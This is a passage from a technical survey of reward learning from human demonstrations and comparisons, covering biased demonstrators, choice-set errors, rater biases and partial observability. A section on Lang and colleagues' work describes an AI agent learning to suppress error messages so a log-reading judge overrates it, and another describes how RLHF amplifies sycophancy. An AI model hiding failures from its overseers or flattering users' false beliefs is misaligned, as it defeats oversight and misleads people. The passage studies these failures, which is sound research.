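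*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can achieve with real people's comparisons. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between them. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 per cent of the time. Pooling the comparisons for each task with a Bradley-Terry model produced an order that had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one.

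Relying on the majority answer for each pair of clips requires many answers when the clips are nearly equal. If 51 per cent of people prefer the better clip, it takes about 6,800 answers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. A wrong majority rules out the true reward, however little the clips differ. Most language-model datasets have only one answer per pair, so there is no majority to use. A learner can instead look for the reward that contradicts the fewest answers, so that answers to some questions can correct errors in others, but this is the slow kind of learning that Kallus describes.

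Shared mistakes are worse because adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the worse clip, the majority of 15 is wrong 79 per cent of the time and the majority of 101 is wrong 98 per cent of the time. The lawyers may have shared a mistake by favouring longer answers. The better answers in their study were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to make them the longer ones and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over coin flips was associated with length. They assume that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and they caution that longer legal work may really be better.

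The third weakness appears when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose everyone agrees that a vase should arrive on time rather than late, and late rather than broken. A robot can take a slow route that is always late or a fast one that is on time nine times in ten and breaks the vase otherwise. The fast route is better only if the difference in value between late and broken is less than nine times the difference between on time and late. Comparisons among the three outcomes can't show whether this is true, however many are collected, so the experimenter would have to ask about the gamble itself.

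### People who plan badly

Systematic mistakes affect the two data sources at different points. Suppose the owner of the room looks only two moves ahead. From the start they see a return of 5 across the rug and nothing in the other direction, so with β = 1 they step onto the rug 99 per cent of the time. Someone who planned properly would do so only 85 per cent of the time even if the rug didn't matter at all. A Boltzmann learner that watches this first move therefore infers that the owner likes the robot to be on the rug. The same owner, shown the two complete routes side by side, has nothing left to plan and prefers the detour 91 per cent of the time. (This comparison is a derivation and assumes that people judge by return.)

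If the learner knows that the owner looks two moves ahead, it can use the demonstrations, because the frequency of the step onto the rug then reveals the penalty. Chan and colleagues tested this with a range of biases in *Human irrationality*. They simulated biased people by altering one part at a time of the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Some of the simulated people had the myopic, extremal, optimistic or pessimistic biases that Ghosal and colleagues also studied. Others chose noisily, overestimated their control over events or felt losses more strongly than gains. In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew the person's bias then chose among 64 possible rewards.

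For every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a perfectly rational person. This is because rational people often behave identically under different rewards. In one grid, a rational person always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so the learner can infer nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted person takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so the learner can infer from their path whether it is. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the learner gave the true one a typical probability of 0.50 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.44 at five steps and 0.25 at seven, which is no better than guessing. The statistical test in the random environments used the best strength of each bias, so it shows only that biases can help at some strength.

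The benefit disappears if the learner's model omits the bias. A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could end up further from the truth than if it had kept its prior. In the grid, someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the large reward at the top and walks to the small one at the bottom. The learner infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, and each further demonstration strengthens that inference. The harm from the wrong model was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

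A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount. These results come from simulations with small sets of rewards, but they suggest that a researcher who suspects short-sightedness should model it roughly rather than wait for an exact model.

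### People who demonstrate in order to teach

A person can also depart from the model on purpose. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone just walking uses either equally often, while someone teaching the robot always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees a person walk on the pavement, it raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds if it assumes ordinary ("literal") behaviour, and to one if it assumes teaching.

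Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is safer. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. They prove that

```
U(teaching person, robot that expects teaching)
  ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot)
  ≥ U(literal person, literal robot)
  ≥ U(literal person, robot that expects teaching)
```

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the type of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because the teacher adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as someone who isn't trying to teach. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it doesn't necessarily lose less when its assumption about the person is wrong, since the gap at the top of the list can be larger than the gap at the bottom.

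An experiment tested this with demonstrations from 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or lost them points. Half the people earned points only for their own moves, and the others also earned points for what a learner would later do after watching them. As predicted, a robot did worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed they were literal. More surprisingly, the robot that assumed people were literal did at least as well as the other even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When that mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, which explains only part of the gap.

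A mixture of the two models also failed to improve the robot's inferences, even though it predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan give an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring its cause. The better predictor gains its advantage on actions that only one reward could have produced, which leave no doubt about the reward, and does worse on ambiguous actions. (The printed calculation has a cube where there should be a square. With the correction, the inferential likelihood is 0.125 for the better predictor and 0.148 for the other model, as the claim requires.) This qualifies Hong and colleagues' advice to improve the human model, because predicting behaviour better needn't make the inferred reward more accurate.

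The proof covers any situation with a shared payoff, including comparisons, where a perfect teacher may choose the clip they like less. Suppose the learner expects 20 per cent of people to choose clip A over clip B, and a particular person, answering honestly, would choose A 45 per cent of the time. Choosing A multiplies the learner's belief in that person's true reward by 2.25, and choosing B multiplies it by 0.69, so this person would teach best by choosing A, although they like B slightly more. Few people probably answer this way, since they would need to know what the learner expects.

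### People who are still learning

Someone may also choose poorly at first because they don't yet know what is good for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers. An observer sees which films the person chose but not how much they enjoyed each one.

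How much the observer can infer depends on what the person does once they have learned. One model requires only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying their latest action, but can't recover the rest of the reward. This is because a person who always chooses the first option meets the requirement both when that option is the only good one and when all options are equally good. The observer sees the same behavior in both cases, so any guess at the reward is badly wrong in at least one of them.

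In the other model, the person chooses noisily throughout, and their estimates of the reward converge to the truth. The observer can then count how often the person takes each action and invert the Boltzmann formula, as though the person had known the true reward from the start. If the person's accumulated error after T steps is of order √T, the observer's average error per step shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The bound on the observer's error grows as the rarest action gets rarer, and the observer has to know β to determine the scale of the reward.

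In the room, the true advantage gap at the start is 2.29. If the owner makes the first 100 of 1,000 decisions there at random and then follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, an observer who ignores the learning period infers a gap of 1.88. After 10,000 decisions, the observer infers 2.24. More data therefore corrects the error from early mistakes, unlike most of the other systematic errors here, provided the person finishes learning. An observer who knows when learning ended can drop the early data.

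Comparisons avoid the problem if the person knows what they want and is only learning to steer the robot, because they can already answer comparisons correctly. But someone who is still finding out which films they like will misjudge them in both comparisons and demonstrations.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't avoid the harm from assuming the wrong bias by inferring the bias from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Every reward is compatible with every way of behaving, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. An owner who takes the detour might want a clean rug and plan well, or want nothing and act from habit. They might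 also want a dirty rug, hate reaching the goal and consistently do the worst thing for themselves.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, and most of the paper argues that this fails. An explanation counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can produce its planner and reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Adding a few instructions to a record of the behaviour gives an explanation in which the person acts from habit and wants nothing, or one in which they want to do exactly what they did, so these empty explanations are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs in the true explanation also takes only a few instructions, so a person's reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

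Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because a realistic account of human bias needs so much detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign reversal shows that simplicity can't identify the true explanation. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed planner makes the same predictions everywhere. The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and observation can't supply them.

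The same argument can be derived for comparisons. A comparison is a choice between two options, and a rule that turns rewards into answers can ignore or reverse the reward, just as a planner can. In the Bradley-Terry model, a negative β gives the reversed explanation. The usual model excludes this by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

That assumption fixes the sign but leaves a subtler ambiguity. Suppose the answers imply a score s for each clip, and people's judgement adds a bias b to the true return r. The data determine only the sum

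```
s = r + b
```

so any r fits if b makes up the difference. If people favour long answers, comparisons can't show whether they want length or are misled by it. Yang and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with their lawyers.

Shah and colleagues tested what a learner can do with some normative assumptions. They assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and added one other assumption. The learner either was given the reward in some tasks, or started with a near-optimal planner and adjusted both planner and reward to fit the observed behavior. The learner's planner was a neural network. The simulated people were an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table averages the published results.

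| Learner | Six people without noise | The same six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality, calculates plans almost exactly | 96% | 48% |
| Assumes optimality, neural planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice, neural planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |

Learning the planner was the best choice for someone who had to use a neural network and didn't know what kind of person to expect. But replacing the network with an almost exact calculation gained nine points for people who acted without noise, more than learning their biases did. The starting point was also essential, because without it the same joint training obtained 2.6 per cent of the possible reward, as one would expect if a reward and its opposite fit the data equally well.

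Shah and colleagues' results in the first row of the table seem to contradict Chan and colleagues' because the two studies measure different things. Five of the six people without noise were biased, yet a learner that assumed they were optimal still did very well. Shah and colleagues score only the robot's behaviour, and they suggest that a robot does well once it knows where the best reward is, which even a biased person usually reveals. Chan and colleagues score the learner's belief about the whole reward. A biased demonstrator can therefore teach a robot what to do in one grid while leaving it wrong about most of what the person values.

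### Biases that people share when they compare

People's comparisons of language model answers also contain systematic biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which annotators tend to choose the longer answer and the one that matches the user's beliefs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a popular training set for reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4 per cent.

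Systematic biases in raters' choices carry over directly into the learned reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts them with random mistakes, which often do little harm when a neural network learns the reward. If raters working under the same conditions share a bias that moves a preference from 50 to 53 per cent, a Bradley-Terry learner adds 0.12 to the reward of the favoured answer.

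A small reward bonus for one feature can have a large effect on behaviour. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and reward models then preferred the list version 89.5 per cent of the time. Across all features and models, the reward model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. Some of this strong preference for lists can arise without any fault in training. A preference of 65.5 per cent corresponds to a bonus of 0.64, and a reward model with exactly that bonus would score the list version higher in every pair where nothing else differed, so an optimiser would always choose it. This effect can't explain all the results, because the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs (−0.12) and a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

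*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when the inferred reward favours answers that agree with a user's false belief. If Bradley-Terry holds, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the reward still favours agreement as long as the bias towards agreement is large compared with the average error of the fit. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough. For example, if people prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are −0.09 and the reward favours correction.

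Optimising the reward can amplify a small bias in people's comparisons. Suppose that people prefer answers that agree with their beliefs 62 per cent of the time, which gives those answers a reward bonus of 0.49, and that nothing else affects the reward. If a language model agrees with false beliefs 30 per cent of the time before training, it will do so 83 per cent of the time after training with a penalty of weight 0.2 for moving away from the original model. If the developer instead samples ten answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, that answer will agree with the false belief 97 per cent of the time.

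For each of many prompts that contained a mistake, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made agreement more common, while on the other prompts it made agreement less common. These figures describe reward models, so they don't directly measure the annotators' bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may share the user's misconception, and conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

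Correcting a known bias can introduce new errors or leave other biases in place. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that length and other biases persist in current reward models, and notes that corrections for length often go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. It also warns that when a reward model relies on several features like length, correcting for one redirects the optimiser to the others. *BA-DPO* (2026) likewise finds that correcting for length leaves a second bias in place. Its method estimates a separate bias for each annotator, but only for attributes that the developer has declared to be biases. That declaration is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a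 learner needs.

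## Wrong assumptions about what the person knew and could choose

A learner can infer the wrong reward even from an unbiased person if it is wrong about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes they saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

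The same can happen in the room with the rug. Suppose the owner doesn't know that the top right corner opens onto the goal, so they only consider the quick route, with a return of 5, and the slow one, with a return of 4.05. With β = 1, they take the quick route 72 per cent of the time and the slow one otherwise. If a learner assumes they also considered the detour, the reward it infers has to account for their never taking it. If the learner fixes the goal's reward at its true value of 10 and applies the choice formula to all three routes, its best fit is a reward of +1.6 for stepping onto the rug, when the true reward is −4.

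### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed choice set relates to the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person does something the learner assumed was impossible, because the learner can detect those and fall back on a safe behaviour.

They tested each class on 24 cases across four simulated grids with lava and a goal. The learner knew how much the goal was worth and had to infer the weights of lava and of each extra step. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the learner interpreted it assuming the wrong set. The table shows performance loss relative to a learner with the right choice set, so a negative loss means the error helped.

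| Class | Assumed choice set | Best option | Average performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the real one | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the real one | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set usually didn't change the robot's route enough to matter. The averages depend on a few bad cases. The worst B3 case, with a loss of 24.7, accounts for half of that class's average.

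The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Theorem 1 explains why. Let R(X, c) be the true return that a robot achieves if it assumes choice set X and sees the person choose c. If the real set is X and the assumed set is Y, the loss is

```
loss(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)
```

If the person would choose the same c from either set, swapping the sets only reverses the sign of the loss. The losses therefore average to zero when every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. But a particular learner has one wrong choice set, and nothing cancels its error unless designers overestimate people's options exactly as often as they underestimate them. The theorem also doesn't apply if limited options force the person to choose something worse, as in both B classes.

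B3 is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one example, the person could choose only between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The true weights on lava and on extra steps were both negative. A learner whose assumed set also included worse paths (B2) correctly inferred that lava was bad, but wrongly inferred that the person liked long paths. When the other paths in the assumed set were all shorter and had less lava (B3), the learner inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths.

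Freedman and colleagues also simulated a more natural mistake. In a fifth grid, the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a real person might if they took "goal" to mean the end, so they demonstrated a long path through lava. The learner assumed that they had considered the lava-free path and rejected it. The performance loss was 0.666, and the learner was also less certain about the reward than it would have been with the right choice set (an entropy change of −0.614).

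They suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But it also makes B2 more likely, which includes both the peanut buyer and the person who only considered paths to the goal. A set that is too large is also harder to detect than one that is too small. If the set is too small, the person will eventually do something outside it, but no demonstration can show that the person overlooked an option.

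### What a comparison still leaves out

Comparisons avoid most of this error because the learner picks both options and shows them to the person. Someone who sees the two packets of peanuts side by side can choose the better one. If the experimenter never shows the cheap packet, the learner finds out nothing about that packet but doesn't infer anything false. The owner who didn't know about the route through the top right corner will see it in a clip of the detour and can then take it into account.

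People may still want to answer "neither". Suppose the screen offers that button and people choose among all three answers by the Boltzmann rule. The odds of A against B don't depend on the third answer, so the learner can discard every "neither" and still infer the right gap in return. It only loses the information about whether either clip was acceptable. Counting "neither" as a tie does more damage. Let "neither" have a value of 0 and β be 1. If the clips are worth 4 and 2, the learner infers a gap of 1.9 instead of 2. If they are worth −2 and −4, 87 per cent of people answer "neither" and the inferred gap shrinks to 0.2. (These figures are a derivation.)

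A viewer may also mark both clips down because the robot could have done something better that neither clip shows. The viewer is then judging partly by regret, which makes no difference when both clips start in the same place.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The owner who didn't know about the top right corner was wrong about what was possible. People are also wrong about how likely things are, and a learner may be wrong about what those people believe. By Theorem 5 in Skalse and Abate's sensitivity paper, if the learner assumes one transition function and the person acts on another, the worst-case STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is at least 0.5, however close the two functions are. The theorem covers every demonstrator model whose predictions don't change under S'-redistribution of the reward, including the three standard ones.

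Suppose two owners believe that, on the slippery floor, a step right from the start reaches the rug half the time. The first owner's reward is still −4 for reaching the rug and 0 for staying put, while the second owner's is 996 for reaching it and −1,000 for staying put. Given their belief, the step's average reward is −2 for both owners, so they behave identically. If the step actually succeeds 51 per cent of the time, its average reward is −2.04 for the first owner and 17.96 for the second. A learner that assumes 51 per cent infers the same reward for both owners because their behaviour is the same, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

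Skalse and Abate give a less contrived example with a larger error, in a grid that wraps around at the edges. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to go right either goes straight right or slips diagonally to one side or the other, with equal chances of all three. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, but so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each slip. If leftward moves earn the opposite rewards, a demonstrator on the slippery floor behaves the same way under both reward functions. On a dry floor, the first makes the robot go right forever and the second makes it go left.

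As with a wrong discount factor, the worst case arises only if the reward can take any value. Hong and colleagues' bound for wrong transitions limits the size of the reward, so it shrinks with the error. When there is only one number to infer, the error in the inferred reward can be modest. Suppose the owner can take a sure 5.5 or gamble on a shortcut that reaches a goal worth 10 half the time and otherwise earns nothing. They think the shortcut works 60 per cent of the time, so they value it at 6. A Boltzmann learner that models the owner as knowing the real chance infers that the goal is worth 12. It overestimates the reward by a fifth, the same proportion by which the owner overestimates the chance.

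The robot will then take the gamble, as the owner would, and lose 0.5 on average. Probably no one would want a robot to copy their mistake about the odds, whereas with a wrong discount factor, the robot was arguably right to copy the person's impatience.

### Which comparisons need a model of the environment

If people judge clips by return, the formula for their answers has no transition function, so Theorem 5 doesn't apply. The two owners with the slippery floor are easy to tell apart, because the first prefers a clip in which the robot stays put to one in which it reaches the rug, and the second prefers the reverse. Comparisons of whole episodes still protect against a wrong transition function, but no longer against a wrong discount factor. Unlike shaping, S'-redistribution changes how the returns of individual episodes compare, so its effect shows up in people's answers. This is a derivation,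 as is the next example. The robot still needs the right transition function to plan, but it can learn that by trying things out.

Regret comparisons do need a model of the environment, because regret depends on what the robot could have achieved. Suppose a viewer wrongly believes that the top right corner is a dead end. They think the best return from the start is 5, by the quick route, and that a step up lowers it to 4.05. With β = 1, they prefer a clip of the step onto the rug to one of the step up 72 per cent of the time. A viewer who knew the room would prefer the step up 91 per cent of the time. A learner that doesn't account for the false belief will send the robot across the rug, just as it would if it learned from this person's demonstrations. S'-redistribution doesn't change regret either, so the argument behind Theorem 5 applies here too.

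Even return comparisons need a model of the environment if the learner can't see the full state. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, the learner estimates the hidden state with a model it has learned from data. The expected error in the estimated state after t steps is at most

```
(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)  ×  error added per step

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)
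```

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the robot takes the same action in two different states, and κ_O measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. If α is below 1, the effect of the past fades fast enough for the error to level off. For example, with κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the total error never exceeds twice the error per step. In the original room, where every move succeeds, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. More comparisons don't reduce this part of the error, because it comes from the model of the environment.

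### Judges who see only part of what happened

Comparisons can also be wrong when the judge can't see everything. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The judges sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only between the ball and the camera.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a learner infers in such cases. When a sequence of states s occurs, the judge sees only an observation O(s). From this they form a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have occurred, and they judge by the expected return under that belief. A learner that assumes they saw everything infers, up to a constant,

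```
G_obs(s) = Σ over s' of  B(s' | O(s)) × G(s')
```

G_obs is how good the behaviour looks to the judge. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, the learned policy maximises the expected value of G_obs instead of the true return.

They define two ways for this to go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes the judge overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, the policy makes the judge underestimate it less, but at the cost of true return. Theorem 4.5 says that if the learned policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal to the judge, at least one of the two must occur. The reason is that

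```
apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation
```

The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its return must be overestimated more or underestimated less than the best policy's.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the return, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed installation subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. The judge reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. The table shows the expected returns in two situations.

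| Policy | Likely success, trusting judge: true return | Apparent return | Unlikely success, suspicious judge: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first situation, the installation succeeds half the time and the judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure. The agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the judge would have to put that chance above 83 per cent. In the second situation, the installation succeeds only one time in ten and the judge is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks suspicious, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is overjustification.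 Making the judge more suspicious therefore replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

Lang and colleagues note that neither failure occurs if the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. The judge would then estimate the policy's average return correctly, whatever the log contained. Real judges can't do this, particularly while training keeps changing the policy.

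### Modelling what the judge believes

If the learner knows the judge's beliefs, it can interpret each answer as being about what the judge thought had happened. In four simulated cases, a learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy three times, while the standard learner never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the answers hadn't fully determined the return.

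The remaining ambiguity can be dangerous. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the judge's answers determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the judge's belief. A return function that gives a huge reward for success with the error-hiding command can fit those answers perfectly. In another example from the same paper, some of the return functions that fit lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem and maximising the apparent return.

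When no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an at most proportional error in the inferred return (their Theorem 5.4). The constant of proportionality grows as the answers come closer to being ambiguous. This is a much better guarantee than demonstrations have when the assumed transitions are wrong, but it requires the learner to know roughly what the judge believes after every possible observation.

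People don't have a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log file, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or has a security vulnerability. The true return is a weighted sum of the features present, and the judge's score applies the same weights to the features the judge believes are present. Lang and Forré call the model complete if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the judge believed in, in which case the learner can recover the true return.

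In one example, a judge scores four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability. Since the judge never believes they are seeing a vulnerability, their scores contain no information about how bad one is, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores perfectly. Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability the judge notices solves the problem, even though they still miss the other one. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability lowers the value by 5. The judge gives 2 to the code with the missed vulnerability and −3 to the code with the obvious one. A learner that correctly models what the judge noticed infers the correct penalty of 5. A learner that assumes the judge noticed both, and is given the value of valid code, averages the implied penalties of 0 and 5 and infers 2.5.

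The learner doesn't need to know exactly which features the judge uses. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model also works if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model can. Making the model richer helps with the second requirement but can make completeness harder to achieve, because a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity and needs more varied observations to remove it. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most of the concepts people use. The proposal was preliminary and included no experiments. It also requires the AI model to represent what the judge believes, including their mistakes.

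### When demonstrators can't see everything

A demonstrator's limited view does the same damage if it always hides something they care about (the examples here are derivations). Suppose a dust sheet covers the rug, so the owner doesn't know it is there. With β = 1, they step onto it from the start 85 per cent of the time, and a learner that knows where the rug is infers that they don't mind stepping on it. If they judge clips in which the sheet covers the rug, they prefer the quick route to the detour 85 per cent of the time, and the learner draws the same conclusion. Even a learner that knows about the sheet can't recover the penalty from either source, because the owner never believes a rug is there.

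Demonstrations are safer than comparisons when the danger is that the robot will hide something. Someone installing CUDA has no reason to hide the error messages from themselves, so their demonstrations give no evidence that hiding errors is desirable.

People who can't see everything often look before they act, and a learner can mistake this for enjoyment of looking. Suppose the owner rolls up the rug on half of all days and can't remember whether they have done so today. Looking takes one step and gives an expected return of 7.33, compared with 7.29 for taking the detour without looking. If the rug is rolled up, looking reduces the best possible return from 9 to 8.1. A learner that assumes the owner is optimal and already knew the rug was rolled up can explain the first look only if looking is worth at least 0.9 in itself. Comparisons by return don't cause this mistake, since a viewer who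 sees that the rug is rolled up prefers the clip without the delay.

An experimenter can also give a judge more information after the event, such as a second camera angle or the full error log, whereas a demonstrator needs the information before acting. If doing this for every judgement is impractical, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information with many based on partial information. But more information doesn't help people who can't assess it. For example, a judge may see every line of a long mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

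## Using both data sources together

Someone who steers a robot and also compares clips of it is presumably pursuing the same reward in both tasks. A learner can therefore look for one reward that explains all the data. If the person's choices are independent once the reward is fixed, the two likelihoods multiply and their logarithms add:

```
log L(θ) = Σ over demonstrated moves  log P(move | state; β_D θ)
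         + Σ over comparisons         log P(A preferred to B; β_C θ)
```

Here θ holds the weights of the reward, and β_D and β_C are the rationality coefficients that the learner assumes for demonstrations and comparisons. If both coefficients are wrong by the same factor, only the scale of the inferred θ changes, as with a single source. If the ratio of β_D to β_C is wrong, the two sources imply rewards of different sizes. No single rescaling can then correct both errors, and the inferred θ is a compromise between the two sources.

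The assumed coefficients also determine how much weight each source gets in that compromise. A choice between two options adds curvature to the log-likelihood in proportion to β²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the better option. Tripling β_D therefore has about the same effect as collecting nine times as many demonstrations, as long as the predicted choices stay fairly even.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines the sources in this way, with a separate β for demonstrations. Its printed formula for demonstrations leaves out the sum over all the other paths the person could have taken, even though that sum depends on the reward. Used literally, the formula implies that the person likes any feature the demonstration contains, so someone who takes the shortest possible route, of two steps, would seem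 to like taking steps.

### A conflict over the rug

The following example is a derivation. The owner of the room with the rug now assigns a penalty of 2 to each step onto the rug and 1 to each minute of delay. They apply these penalties correctly when they compare clips. When they steer, the controls distract them and they act as though the rug penalty were only 0.5. Their true β is 1 in both tasks, and each choice ends the episode, so no choice requires planning.

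The learner receives the same number of choices from each source. Half of them concern only the rug and half concern only a minute's delay. The owner avoids the rug 62 per cent of the time when steering and 88 per cent of the time when comparing. They avoid the delay 73 per cent of the time in both tasks. The table shows what the learner infers if it assumes β = 1 for comparisons.

| Assumed β for demonstrations | Rug penalty | Delay penalty | Ratio |
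|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.8 |

The true ratio is 2. Whatever β the learner assumed, it would infer 2 from comparisons alone and 0.5 from demonstrations alone. A robot that can avoid the rug by taking a minute longer should do so, but with β_D = 3 it drives across. A developer could easily choose that value by treating the owner as an expert driver. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. Even the correct β gives a ratio that matches neither the owner's steering nor their judgement, because the error isn't in β.

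### What a conflict reveals

If the owner were only noisier when steering, the log odds for the rug and the delay would both be smaller in the demonstrations than in the comparisons, by the same factor. But the log odds for the rug are 0.5 in the demonstrations and 2 in the comparisons, while those for the delay are 1 in both, so no pair of coefficients can fit all four. The learner has three free values (two penalties and the ratio of the coefficients) to fit four probabilities. With about 100 choices of each of the four types, a likelihood-ratio test at the 5 per cent level would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the misfit. If the data covered only the rug, the learner could fit both log odds by making β_D a quarter of β_C.

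With both sources, we can also test the model of the demonstrator when the reward is unrestricted, which we can't do with demonstrations alone. Once comparisons of single steps have determined the reward of every move in the room, the model has to predict seven free action probabilities with only β_D left to adjust.

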